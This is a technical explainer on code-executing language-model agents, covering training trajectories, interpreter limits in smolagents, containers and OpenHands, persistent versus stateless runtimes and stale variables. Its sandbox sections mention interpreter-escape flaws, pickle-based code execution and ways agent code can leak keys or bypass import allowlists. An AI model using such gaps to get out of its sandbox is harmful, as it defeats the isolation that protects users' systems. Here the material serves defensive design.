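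Wang and colleagues started from successful runs with more than two turns and favoured those in which the model hit an error and later repaired it. They removed runs that formatted code incorrectly or failed to respond to the user properly. They also removed any run in which every code block produced an error, even if the final answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model to write faulty code and guess the answer.

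These last filters removed only 259 of 7,398 runs (3.5%). Most of the selection therefore happened earlier, when the researchers chose difficult tasks and kept successful runs with several turns.

To create CodeActAgent, the team trained two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on these trajectories together with about 69,000 general conversations. They also trained versions on the conversations alone. The table compares the two on MINT, a set of tasks that allow several turns, and MiniWoB++, a set of computer tasks in which the model writes its actions as text instead of code:

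| Model and test | With CodeActInstruct | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MINT tasks like those in training | 51.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 2, other MINT tasks | 20.4 | 15.5 |
| Llama 2, MiniWoB++ | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Mistral, MINT tasks like those in training | 57.4 | 32.9 |
| Mistral, other MINT tasks | 32.4 | 23.0 |
| Mistral, MiniWoB++ | 46.2 | 47.8 |

Training on the trajectories helped on both groups of MINT tasks, but much more on those that resembled the training data. Llama 2 did considerably worse on MiniWoB++ after this training. The experiment does not show whether favouring runs with repaired errors helped, because the researchers did not train a comparison model on runs chosen without that preference.

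Habits from training can also persist when the prompt contradicts them. May and colleagues trained a model on trajectories from a persistent runtime and then tested it in a stateless one. The test prompt included an instruction, a status banner and worked examples for the stateless runtime. When the model could make up to 80 tool calls in a block, it still averaged 3.8 turns per task that raised a `NameError` for variables the runtime had cleared.

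### Evidence on individual instructions

No one has measured the effect of each individual rule in the CodeAct, smolagents, KodeAgent and Symbolica prompts. A researcher could do this with an ablation, removing one rule and repeating the same tasks with everything else unchanged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that deleting guidance also shortens the prompt, so it changes two things at once. Replacing the rule with neutral text of the same length could separate the two effects.

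In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained that Claude Code had got worse, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and tested the results on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

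A drop on one of several evaluations could be chance, although that is less likely because it appeared in two models. The result is relevant to CodeAct's prompt, which includes an instruction for the model to be concise but still express its thoughts. A strict word limit may save tokens by cutting reasoning that the model would have used in later turns.

*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) tested individual rules in a related setting. Models wrote network software from a specification, and the researchers attacked the software to see whether it followed the rules. One rule should have stopped the software from accepting a reply that claimed authority over an unrelated part of the internet's naming system. Attacks using such a reply succeeded in 2 of 12 runs, both before and after the researchers added a worked example of this exact attack to the specification. With so few runs, the test could have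 missed a small improvement.

The researchers also deleted rules from a specification for software that reassembles fragments of data. Without the rule about overlapping fragments, the attacks it covered succeeded in 4 of 76 attempts, up from none of 84. An attack covered by a different rule, about the first fragment, also became more common, rising from 3 of 42 attempts to 6 of 39. The paper concludes that deleting a rule can affect more than the cases that rule covers. That is plausible, but an increase this small could easily be chance.

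Adding more rules can also make each one less effective. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns users' corrections of coding agents into rules for later tasks. Agents that received only the rules relevant to their current task violated users' preferences less often than agents that received the full list. The difference was 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points across six settings, and task scores changed by at most 0.6 points. Agents with the shorter list still broke some rules. The full system also checked the agents' work and intervened when it found a violation, which reduced violations by a further 0.7 to 2.7 points on MemoryArena, one of the study's benchmarks.

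## Limits enforced by the execution environment

Limits enforced by the execution environment apply whatever code the model writes, whereas a model can ignore a rule in its prompt. For example, the interpreter can block the import of certain modules. A developer can build such limits into the interpreter, as smolagents does by default, or run ordinary Python inside a container or virtual machine that separates it from the rest of the computer.

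### An interpreter that checks each step

Python's `exec` function runs a whole block of code at once, so the harness cannot check individual steps. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the default interpreter in smolagents, `LocalPythonExecutor`, first parses the code into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the program as nested parts called nodes. For `total = price * 3`, the top node is an assignment. It contains the name `total` and a multiplication, which in turn contains the name `price` and the number 3. The interpreter looks up `price`, multiplies it by 3 and stores the result under `total`. It can apply a rule at any node, and it raises an error if it reaches a kind of operation that its developers have not defined.

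The interpreter checks the name of each imported module against the import allowlist. Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, lists the eleven modules that smolagents permits by default, including ones for arithmetic, dates and text patterns. The `csv` module is not among them, so the sales example would stop at its first line. The error message lists the permitted modules, so the model can try another approach, but the failed attempt uses up a turn.

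When a block of code contains a forbidden import, the lines before the import still take effect. A syntax error is safer because the interpreter cannot parse the block and so runs none of it. Jupyter notebooks accept shell commands that start with an exclamation mark, but these are syntax errors in the smolagents local executor, so an agent that uses it cannot run `!pip install` to add a missing package.

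Code can also reach forbidden modules through permitted ones. Python's `random` module, for example, imports `os`, which can delete files and start other programs. The interpreter allows `random` but blocks access to `os` through it.

A similar question is whether authorizing a large package should also authorize its subpackages, such as `numpy.random`. In spring 2025, according to release notes reproduced by the security company Safety CLI, Hugging Face let developers authorize a package together with its subpackages. It acknowledged that listing each one would be safer but found the broader permission "much more practical". By August it had reversed this choice and told developers to list each subpackage, or to use a wildcard such as `numpy.*` to permit them all.

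Authorizing one broad module can undo much of the restriction. A developer whose agent analyses tables will probably permit pandas, a data library. But pandas can write files as well as read them, so the agent could overwrite `sales.csv` without importing `os`. Williams notes that a lesson in Hugging Face's course on agents authorizes pandas and other modules that give access to files.

Williams recommends keeping the default list and writing a dedicated tool for anything else the agent needs. That is safer, but it gives up the direct access to installed software that raised scores in Mak and colleagues' tests.

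### Limits on operations, time and output

The local executor stops a `while` loop after a million iterations and a block of code after ten million operations. These caps stop infinite loops, but they can also stop legitimate work. For example, a loop over two million rows with ten operations per row would exceed the operation cap. A pandas function could do the same calculation without reaching the cap, because the interpreter counts only the steps in the agent's own code and not the work inside the library. A separate per-turn cap counts tool calls instead of operations.

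Counting operations does not limit how long a block runs or how much memory it uses. The line `time.sleep(3600)` is a single call to a permitted module, but it takes an hour. The expression `10 ** (10 ** 10)` involves only two exponentiations, but its result has ten billion digits. Pydantic's *Resource Limits* describes a newer interpreter that limits both memory and time and rejects almost any calculation with an exponent above about 4.3 billion. The documented settings for smolagents' local executor include a time limit, 30 seconds by default in version 1.25.0, but no memory limit.

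A timeout can leave a block half done. Suppose an agent sends 100 invoices in a loop, at half a second each. When the 30 seconds run out, it has sent about 60. If the model then runs the same block again, those 60 customers receive a second invoice. The agent can guard against this by adding each customer to a list after sending the invoice. Variables normally survive an error, as `rows` did in the sales example, so the next block can read the list and continue from there. The agent should still check whether the next customer on the original list was already sent an invoice, because the timeout may have come after the program sent the invoice but before it updated the list.

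Some time limits stop the harness from waiting without stopping the code. Python has no standard way to end a thread by force, as a contributor explains in *How kill a Thread?*, a discussion on Python's forum. If a harness runs the agent's code in a thread and stops waiting after 30 seconds, a loop that sends invoices may keep sending them after the model receives the timeout message. A harness that runs the code in a separate process can kill that process, but this destroys every variable in it. Some harnesses therefore try to interrupt the code first and kill the process only if that fails.

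The limit on printed output keeps long output from filling the model's context. By default, the local executor keeps at most 50,000 characters, or about 12,000 tokens of English text. However, the missing part may contain the line the model needs.

When output is too long, the best part to cut depends on what it contains, because a test program often lists its failures at the end, while a table has its column names at the start. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to editors, cuts from the beginning. The shell tool in *Bash tool runtime* saves the full output to a file when it shortens what the model reads.

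A persistent namespace can solve the same problem if the block stored its result in a variable before printing it. The next block can then print a different part. If a function printed its result without returning it, the agent has to call it again, which is risky if the function has side effects.

### Why the local executor is not a security sandbox

A sandbox is an environment that prevents code from affecting anything outside it. Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the reference page for smolagents 1.26.0, states that the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and directs developers to a remote executor for untrusted code. One version earlier, Hugging Face described the local executor as "suitable for running untrusted code".

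Hugging Face's tutorial was more cautious than its old reference page. In 2025 it described the interpreter as a first layer of security that was "certainly not watertight", but added that the company had used it for many purposes without ever seeing damage. This is weak evidence of security, because a well-known model rarely generates harmful code during ordinary work. Security notices from Tenable (*CVE-2025-5120*) and INCIBE (*CVE-2026-4963*, 2026) record that researchers found flaws that let code escape from the interpreter and that Hugging Face released patches, at least one of which was incomplete.

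Code can also do harm without escaping. In the tutorial's example, an agent with permission to use Pillow, an image library, could fill the disk by saving thousands of images. Its loop of 10,000 saves is far below the cap of a million iterations. As printed, the example would overwrite the same file each time, because the file name lacks the `f` prefix that would insert a new number. With the prefix, it would create 10,000 files, and nothing in the interpreter would stop it.

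### Containers and virtual machines

A remote executor runs the agent's code outside the harness's process. It can use a container, which has its own file system but shares the host computer's operating system, or a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer. Smolagents can start a Docker container on the developer's machine or use hosted sandboxes from E2B, Modal and Blaxel. In the Docker version, the code runs in a Jupyter kernel, the Python process behind a Jupyter notebook, so variables persist there too.

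| | Local executor | Docker executor |
|---|---|---|
| What runs the code | Hugging Face's interpreter, on the host | Ordinary Python, in a container |
| Purpose of the developer's import list | Sets which extra modules the code may import | Sets which extra packages to install |
| How the code gets the harness's variables | Directly, in the same process | As copies, in JSON by default |
| What happens to files the code writes | They stay on the host's disk | They disappear with the container unless someone copies them out |

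An agent in a container can use the whole Python language, because the limits apply to the container rather than to each operation. A sample container in Hugging Face's tutorial is limited to 512 megabytes of memory, half a processor core and 100 processes. If the code creates an enormous number or table, it exhausts the container's memory, not the host's.

The harness usually stays on the host, where it calls the model and sends each code block to the sandbox. At the start of a run it also sends the agent's variables. JSON can represent text, numbers, lists and dictionaries, so the `rows` list from the sales example would transfer. An object of a developer-defined type might not transfer, in which case smolagents raises an error.

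A developer can avoid some of these errors by turning on pickle, Python's format for saving objects, as a fallback. Pickle handles many more types, but loading a pickled object can run any code hidden inside it. If the host loads such an object from the sandbox, the code runs on the host, outside the sandbox's protection. Hugging Face turned pickle off by default in version 1.25.0, according to the security company Aikido (2026).

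The sandbox receives a copy of the data, whichever format the harness uses. If the agent corrects a figure in `rows` inside the sandbox, the original on the host does not change.

As the table shows, the list that restricts imports in the local executor adds packages to a remote one. An early version of the tutorial told developers to list everything their tools depended on so that the remote executor could install it. An ordinary Jupyter kernel does not check imports against the list, so the code can use any package in the sandbox and, with internet access, may be able to install others. The sandbox in Google Cloud's *Code Execution* has no network access, which prevents downloads but also prevents the agent's code from contacting a web service directly.

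If the harness stays on the host, the developer's passwords and access keys can stay there too. However, code in the sandbox then cannot call a second agent, because that agent would need a key to reach its model. Developers can solve this by moving the whole system, including the harness, into the sandbox. Hugging Face's examples of this arrangement also pass the developer's access token into the sandbox, which leaves the token unprotected, although the sandbox still protects the host.

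smolagents can delete the sandbox as soon as the agent finishes, using Python's `with` statement or a call to `cleanup()`. This removes the sandbox's variables, installed packages and files. The conversation on the host can remain, so a model that resumes it may read about a variable that no longer exists. Blaxel's virtual machines can hibernate instead, which preserves their memory.

### OpenHands makes its container optional

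The OpenHands platform at first required a sandbox, and started a new Docker container for every task session (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *OpenHands*). A server inside the container passed the agent's actions to a Bash shell, a Jupyter server for Python or a web browser. The Python session kept its variables and started with a library of helper functions for jobs such as editing code and reading PDF files.

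OpenHands gave the container access to the folder holding the user's files, so the agent could change or delete them. The container protected the rest of the computer, but those files need other safeguards, such as user approval or backups.

*The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains why OpenHands stopped requiring a container. The agent and its sandbox were separate processes, and if one crashed while the other kept running, the session could become corrupted. In shared installations, one user's agent could exhaust the container's resources by visiting many web pages with large screenshots, crashing other users' agents. Some users also wanted to run agents directly on their own machines, so the developers had to maintain duplicate versions of some tools.

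The new software development kit (SDK) runs the agent and its tools in a single process on the host by default, so the agent can run commands directly on the host. Developers can isolate the agent by adding a `DockerWorkspace`, with few other changes to the program. The paper's claim that this design preserves flexibility without sacrificing safety is true only for developers who turn isolation on.

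In both modes, the SDK's Bash tool gives a password or key only to commands that mention it by name, and it masks the secret in the output. This keeps the secret out of the model's context, but the command can still send it somewhere else. *ShellToolMiddleware*, the reference page for LangChain's shell tool, warns developers about the same weakness. That tool also passes on all the environment variables of the program that started it, which often include keys, unless the developer supplies a different set.

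The SDK records every message, action and observation in an append-only log. When the history grows too long for the model, the SDK replaces part of it with a summary in the model's context but keeps the original events in the log. If the developer has chosen to save the log, the SDK can reload it after an interruption and continue from the last event it processed.

The log preserves what the agent did and read, but not the memory of the programs it was running. If the agent loads a table into a Python session and the computer then restarts, the restored history shows that the agent loaded the table, but the variable is gone.

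### Persistent shells and files

OpenHands has also moved away from the Jupyter server. It now describes its Python interpreter as "simulated through" a Bash command, and the SDK's ready-made tools run shell commands, edit files and browse the web. Its terminal is based on tmux, which keeps terminal sessions open between commands. OpenEnv's *Terminus Environment* similarly gives a coding agent a single terminal "rather than a notebook".

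In such a setup, the agent in the sales example would probably save its code as `sales.py` and run that file from the shell. Python would start with an empty namespace and discard it when the script ended. After the error about the comma, the agent would edit the script and rerun it, reading `sales.csv` again. Rereading a large file takes time, but it picks up any corrections the user has made since the first run.

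To keep an intermediate result, the agent has to save it to a file. This takes extra code and can lose information. A CSV file, for example, stores dates as plain text, so the next script has to convert them back. But the user can open and check the file, and it survives a crash that would destroy a variable.

A persistent shell has state that the model can lose track of, including the current folder. If the agent moves into a folder of backups on turn 3 and forgets, a command on turn 9 to delete all CSV files will delete the backups. Cloudflare's sandboxes have a setting that prevents this by stopping a change of folder in one command from affecting the next. The company recommends the setting and plans to make it the default. Without it, the current folder carries over between commands but resets if the container restarts after a period of inactivity, so the same command can act on different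 files before and after a break.

Terminals also allow a timeout that leaves the command running. If a command prints nothing new for a set time, the terminal in OpenHands can return the output so far, and the model can decide whether to wait or interrupt the command. An agent can also start Python inside the terminal, as in one of OpenHands' examples, and keep its variables until the Python session ends.

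Whether an agent uses a shell or a persistent Python interpreter may have little effect on how many tasks it completes, judging by Yang and colleagues' experiment with Claude Code and Codex.

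## Persistent and reset interpreters

A persistent runtime keeps the agent's namespace from one turn to the next, while a stateless runtime starts every turn with a fresh one. To define the two exactly, let S₀ be the namespace that the harness prepares before the first turn, which holds the tools. Let W stand for everything outside the namespace, such as files, databases and any records the tools keep. In a persistent runtime, the code cₜ runs in the namespace that the previous turn left behind, and produces an observation oₜ and a new namespace Sₜ:

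(oₜ, Sₜ, Wₜ) = Exec(cₜ, Sₜ₋₁, Wₜ₋₁)

A stateless runtime runs the code in S₀ every time and discards the resulting namespace S′:

(oₜ, S′, Wₜ) = Exec(cₜ, S₀, Wₜ₋₁)

In the sales example, a stateless runtime would have deleted `rows` when the first block failed, so the second block would have had to reread the file. As with KodeAgent, an agent in such a runtime can carry a result forward only by printing it or storing it in W, for instance in a file.

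### What persistence is worth

Suppose a user asks when four people are all free to meet this week. The agent downloads their calendars and lists the free times. The user then says that one of them can't come, and asks which other times now work. In a persistent runtime, the calendars are still in variables, so the agent can answer without calling a tool. In a stateless runtime, it has to download them again unless it printed or saved everything the first time.

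This example comes from a benchmark of 240 such tasks in *I-PTC*, whose system runs the agent's code in a persistent namespace. On the 70 tasks with a follow-up request, agents in a stateless runtime averaged 27 to 31 tool calls per follow-up, depending on the model, while agents using I-PTC averaged 4 to 8. The share of correct answers rose by 8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini, 9 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

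I-PTC also lets the agent look up tool descriptions when it needs them and adds corrections to those descriptions, so these gains do not come from persistence alone. To separate the effects of the three features, the researchers tested them in different combinations with two models. Persistence raised the average success rate in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.7 points, though several of these gains were no larger than the variation between runs. Across eight sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, the change from persistence alone ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.3.

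Persistence increased token use in six of the eight comparisons and reduced it in two. The largest reduction was from 115,000 tokens per task to 85,000, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and both of the other features. With GPT-5.4 mini and neither of those features, persistence raised token use from 72,000 per task to 129,000, probably because the agent took more turns and each one sent the conversation to the model again. The large token savings the paper reports for the full system came mostly from looking up tool descriptions on demand. Persistence did reduce tool calls by 19% to 40% across three models, which matters if the calls are slow or cost money.

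Agents also reuse functions and imports. To measure reuse, the researchers reran each of GPT-5.4's code blocks in an empty namespace, and 61% failed because a variable, function or import was missing. That figure overstates how often agents reuse data, because it includes blocks that only needed an earlier `import` line.

### Keeping a long input in a variable

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, used a persistent namespace to handle inputs too long for a model to read. The harness stores the whole input as a variable. The model's context starts with only a short description of the input, including its length, its opening characters and how to access the rest. The model then writes code that searches the variable or cuts it into pieces, and the harness returns a shortened version of what the code prints.

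The namespace also contains a function that sends text to a language model and returns the reply. Zhang and colleagues call these requests sub-calls. A loop can use sub-calls to ask the same question about each of a thousand pieces and collect the answers in a list, without any piece entering the main model's context. The run ends when the code assigns a value to a variable named `Final`, which the harness returns as the answer. Because code can assemble that value from many parts, it can be longer than any single reply the model could write.

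The length of the input no longer limits the run, but the number of turns still does. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to a 272,000-token context, the size of GPT-5's, the agent has about 136 turns.

The table gives GPT-5's scores out of 100 on three tests. In BrowseComp-Plus, each answer depends on several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify almost every line of its input and combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider almost every pair of lines.

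| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 6–11 million tokens | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| CodeAct agent with sub-calls, input in its context | 0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Agent that repeatedly summarizes its context | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive Language Model without sub-calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
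| Recursive Language Model with sub-calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The difference in performance on BrowseComp-Plus came from keeping the input out of the context. The CodeAct agent also had an interpreter, but its harness put the documents in the context, where they did not fit. Storing them in a file worked as well as storing them in a variable, so this result is stronger evidence for external storage in general than for persistent variables.

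The input for OOLONG-Pairs fits easily in GPT-5's context, but GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing on it. The agent did better by using loops and sub-calls. On OOLONG, the agent without sub-calls did worse than GPT-5 alone, because the task requires classifying lines by meaning and ordinary code can do little more than search for keywords. The two OOLONG tests have only 50 and 20 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

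A model can use the variables only if its context shows that they exist. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) gives a system prompt for a Recursive Language Model. The prompt states that the interpreter persists across turns and that `SHOW_VARS()` lists every variable. The harness cuts printed output at about 20,000 characters, so the prompt advises passing long pieces of the input to a sub-call instead of printing them.

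Training can also improve how a model uses the interpreter. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 runs by a much larger model. Qwen3-8B's scores as a Recursive Language Model rose by a median of 28% across four tests, although the training tasks came from a different collection.

### Saving the namespace, or resetting it on purpose

A persistent namespace normally lasts only as long as the interpreter's process, so the harness has to save it and load it again to resume work later. Ran and colleagues write that CaveAgent can do this and so preserve the agent's complete state between sessions. But they also argue for variables over files because some objects, such as database connections and open files, cannot be saved in a file. A saved namespace would lack those objects, so the preserved state would not be complete, and an agent that resumes would have to reopen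 its connections.

Ran and colleagues also tested whether models keep variables correct over a long conversation. In two scenarios, a smart home and a bank account, each model handled 40 successive steps, and the researchers checked the values in the interpreter directly. DeepSeek-V3.2 got every value right, while Qwen3 Coder, a much smaller model, got 81%. A persistent runtime stores values exactly, but the model can still update them wrongly or overwrite them.

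Some designers reset the namespace so that new code can't overwrite variables still in use. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a system in which the model's program decides what the model will see on its next turn. The next program runs inside the previous one, so if they shared variables, it could overwrite a value that the outer program still needs. O'Connor's language, SPELL, therefore gives each new program a fresh environment.

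The agent can rebuild its variables by including the text of the earlier program at the start of the new one. Running the new program repeats the ordinary calculations but not the earlier tool calls, because SPELL allows only the last expression in a program to make tool calls. The program's text has to include the results of those earlier calls, so the method suits short results better than large tables.

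### Training in one runtime and running in the other

May and colleagues studied how an agent that learned to work in one runtime performs in the other. They needed tasks that an agent can solve in both, but only by accumulating a record of its tool results. Their main task, Opaque Knapsack, is a version of the classic puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity.

Each puzzle has 40 to 65 items with a hidden weight, value and class. The agent can list the items, inspect one to see its attributes, or take one. Only four of the 26 possible classes are allowed, and the agent finds out which by trying to take items. If the class is not allowed, the attempt fails with an error and uses up one call but has no other penalty. If it is allowed, the item goes in the bag and cannot be removed. The score is the total value the agent packs divided by the highest value possible.

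To produce training data, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash attempt each puzzle once in each runtime. They kept 1,000 puzzles for which both attempts met their quality standards. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the persistent runs and another on the stateless runs, then tested both copies in both runtimes on the same 25 new puzzles.

The researchers also varied the per-turn cap, the maximum number of tool calls one code block may make. When a block reaches the cap, the harness stops it before the next call. The model still sees anything the block printed, and variables are kept or cleared depending on the runtime. The caps were 80, which agents rarely reached, and 25, which often interrupted them. Agents had 40 turns in either case, so even the lower cap allowed up to 1,000 calls per puzzle.

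| Trained in | Run in | Score, 80 calls per turn | Tokens per puzzle | Score, 25 calls per turn | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 37,000 | 0.66 | 113,000 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 162,000 | 0.07 | 498,000 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 128,000 | 0.12 | 288,000 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 146,000 | 0.26 | 172,000 |

With the higher cap, moving the agent trained in the persistent runtime to the stateless one lowered its score by 0.15 points (95% interval 0.00 to 0.32), and it used 4.4 times as many tokens. With the lower cap, the move lowered its score by 0.59 points (0.46 to 0.71), to almost zero.

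The stateless-trained agent also did worse in the persistent runtime. It had learned to work by repeating earlier code, but the prompt for the persistent runtime instructed it never to do so. Persistent variables alone would not have prevented it from continuing to print and rebuild its records.

The model trained on stateless runs scored low even in the stateless runtime. This is weak evidence against stateless training, because the two sets of training runs differed in more than the runtime. The stateless runs were about 2.3 times as long, since the agent had to keep restating what it knew, so 117 of the 1,000 lost some content to fit the training limit. None of the persistent runs did.

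### Why the lower cap was so damaging

The persistent-trained agent had learned to inspect all the items in one loop. In simplified form, its first block looks like this:

```python
import json
ids = json.loads(list_items())
records = {}
for i in ids:
    records[i] = json.loads(inspect(i))
```

Suppose there are 50 items. The loop needs 51 calls, including the one that lists the items. With a cap of 80 it finishes, and the agent can start taking items in the same block. With a cap of 25 it stops after 24 inspections. In a persistent runtime, the next block can carry on from there:

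```python
for i in ids:
    if i not in records:
        records[i] = json.loads(inspect(i))
```

In a stateless runtime, `ids` and `records` no longer exist, so the agent lists the items again, inspects the same 24, and reaches the same cap. It can repeat this until it runs out of turns, as it did in 23 of the 25 puzzles.

May and colleagues replayed the recorded runs to count what the agent had done at the lower cap:

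| Persistent-trained agent, 25 calls per turn | Persistent runtime | Stateless runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per puzzle | 89 | 681 |
| Different items inspected | 36.8 | 25.7 |
| Share of inspections that were repeats | 59% | 96% |
| Interruptions after which the agent started again | 0% | 84% |
| Best possible score using only the inspected items | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Share of that score the agent achieved | 80% | 9% |

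The agent in the stateless runtime had seen enough items to score 0.71 if it had chosen the best of them. This figure is on the high side because it assumes the agent also knew which classes were allowed. Even so, the items it hadn't seen account for only a small part of the loss. The agent used so many of its calls on inspections that it rarely got to choosing and taking items.

The agent's first block would have made about 40 calls whether the prompt stated a cap of 25 or 80. The training runs had also used a cap of 25, but exceeding it does little harm in a persistent runtime because the records survive, so the agent had little reason to learn to plan around it.

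If the agent had printed each record inside the loop, the next block could have started from the 25th item, because printed output reaches the model even when the cap stops the block. The prompt for the stateless runtime included an example of this, but the agent rarely followed it.

Raising the turn limit from 40 to 160 did not help the agent in the stateless runtime. On 20 of the puzzles, its score remained at about 0.08, while the same agent in the persistent runtime stayed at 0.66. Most of the longer stateless runs reached a separate time limit before using all their turns.

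### Tasks that the cap did not interrupt

May and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other tasks, training a new pair of agents for each. In Navigation, the agent explores a network of connected places to find a key and reach a locked goal while avoiding traps, and earns partial credit for progress. In Rule Diagnosis, it has to work out a hidden rule that turns one number into another by testing about 30 inputs. The score combines how well its proposed rule matches the outputs with whether it has found the rule's parts. The table shows the persistent-trained agents on all the tasks, including a modified version of Navigation:

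| Task | Persistent, 80 calls | Stateless, 80 calls | Persistent, 25 calls | Stateless, 25 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque Knapsack | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Navigation | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Rule Diagnosis | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Navigation, map queries limited to two places | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Lowering the cap had no clear effect on the gap between runtimes in the original Navigation task or in Rule Diagnosis. The agents wrote short blocks, averaging five calls in Navigation and three in Rule Diagnosis, so they seldom or never reached the lower cap of 25. The total number of calls a task needs is therefore a poor guide to whether a cap will cause trouble. Rule Diagnosis allows more than 25 tests, but the agent spread them over many turns.

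The paper presents extra computation as the main effect of a mismatch under a loose cap. That fits Opaque Knapsack better than the other two tasks, where the agents lost 0.27 to 0.30 points in the stateless runtime with 80 calls available. With only 16 puzzles per task, the size of these losses is uncertain, but they suggest that a mismatch can seriously lower scores even when the cap is loose.

In the modified version of Navigation, the researchers cut the number of places the agent could look up in one call from 50 to two. The agent needed far more calls to draw the same map, and the cap constantly interrupted it. Scores fell in both runtimes. Persistence protects against an interruption only if the agent continues from where it stopped, but the agent in the persistent runtime usually queried the map from the beginning again, even though its variables had survived and its code referred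 to them.

### Keeping the variables was not enough

If the reset caused the failure in Opaque Knapsack, preserving the variables should fix it. May and colleagues tested this with a third runtime, which reset the namespace as usual except after the cap interrupted a block, when it kept that block's variables for the next turn. They did not change the prompt, which still described the runtime as one that resets.

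At the lower cap, preserving the variables raised the agent's score from 0.04 to 0.13, compared with 0.58 in the fully persistent runtime. These scores differ slightly from those above because they come from new runs. The increase closed only 17% of the gap, with a 95% interval of 1% to 36%. Preserving the variables eliminated the errors about missing variables after an interruption, but the agent restarted its inspections as often as before.

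The researchers then had the harness list the variables that had survived. The agent restarted its inspections from the beginning after 31% of interruptions instead of 86%, but its score was still 0.08, the same as in a fresh set of runs without the list. It achieved only 11% of what was possible with the items it had inspected.

The harness listed the surviving variables for the agent, but the rest of the prompt described a reset and gave examples of rebuilding lost data. A consistent prompt, or training on interrupted runs, might have worked better. The harness also didn't resume the interrupted loop or record which item came next. The experiment shows that this agent could not make good use of its variables under these instructions, but not whether a better-informed agent could.

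### How far the results apply

The main result held when May and colleagues repeated the experiment. Lowering the cap widened the gap between runtimes by 0.44 points in the original experiment, 0.55 in a second set of runs with the same agents, 0.51 with Mistral-7B and 0.40 with Llama-3.1-8B. All four used the same 25 Opaque Knapsack puzzles, with one run per puzzle in each condition. The researchers used only Qwen3-8B for the other tasks and for the experiments with preserved variables.

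Each runtime also had its own instructions, status messages and worked examples, so the gap between runtimes measures the combined effect of these and the interpreter. The comparison between caps is cleaner because, within each runtime, only the cap and the number stated in the prompt changed.

All the agents were small models with seven or eight billion parameters, each trained on a single task in a single runtime. Larger models without such training appear to depend much less on persistence. In the *I-PTC* experiments with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a stateless runtime lowered scores by at most 5.7 points out of 100, whereas May and colleagues' agent lost the equivalent of 59. However, those experiments did not impose a low cap on calls, so they do not show how well a larger model would perform if the harness kept interrupting its loops and deleting the results.

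Developers who train an agent on recorded runs can check for this problem before they change its harness. May and colleagues recommend testing the agent in both runtimes with several caps on calls per turn, and reporting its token use and repeated calls along with its score. On Opaque Knapsack, a test with a cap of 80 would have shown that the agent used many tokens but was fairly capable, and would have given little sign that it would fail under a lower cap.

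## Overwritten and outdated variables

A persistent namespace helps an agent only while each variable holds the value that the agent's next block of code relies on. Later code, an interrupted block or a change outside the interpreter can leave a variable with the wrong value. Python often raises no error when this happens, so the agent keeps using it.

### How variables go wrong

| Problem | Example | Result |
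|---|---|---|
| A name reused for something else | One block stores total revenue in `total`, and a later one stores total units there | Code meant for revenue uses units |
| Shadowing | `search = search("hotels in Lima")` | `search` now holds the results, so the next search fails |
| Data changed in place | `prices.sort()`, when another list holds the product names in the original order | Prices no longer match their products |
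| An outdated copy | The agent corrects a figure in `rows` after calculating `best` from it | `best` keeps the old answer |
| An old function still in use | The agent edits `helpers.py` and runs `import helpers` again | Python keeps the version it loaded first |
| An imagined value | The agent stores a result in `best` without printing it, then tells the user what it is | The answer may not match the variable |

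Shadowing occurs when a variable hides a tool or built-in function of the same name. It is usually the easiest of these problems to notice because Python raises an error when code tries to call a list or string as a function.

Changes made in place are harder to spot because two names can refer to the same object. After `raised = prices` there is still only one list, so `raised[0] = 120` also changes `prices`. A function can also modify its arguments with no sign in the code that calls it. *CRABS* (2025), which uses language models to trace how data moves through notebooks, notes that it is hard to tell which code updates a variable without running the code or analyzing the modules it imports.

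Code can keep calling an old function after an attempt to replace it. `importlib.reload(helpers)` loads the edited file, but a name that an earlier block created with `from helpers import convert` still refers to the old function. A user of the agent framework CrewAI reports a similar symptom in *Code Interpreter Reruns Old Code After Fixing Errors*. The agent corrected its code, but the old version seemed to run again and gave the same error, even with caching turned off. The post does not establish the cause.

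Wang and colleagues reported imagined values as a weakness of CodeActAgent. The variable holds the correct value, but the model assumes a different one. This does no harm if the next block refers to the variable by name, because Python uses the real value. The mistake matters when the model writes the imagined value into its code or answer.

### A price increase applied twice

Suppose an agent stored three prices in an earlier turn:

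```python
prices = [100, 200, 300]
```

The user asks for the total after a 20% increase, and the agent writes:

```python
prices = [p * 1.2 for p in prices]
total = sum(prices)
print("Total: " + total)
```

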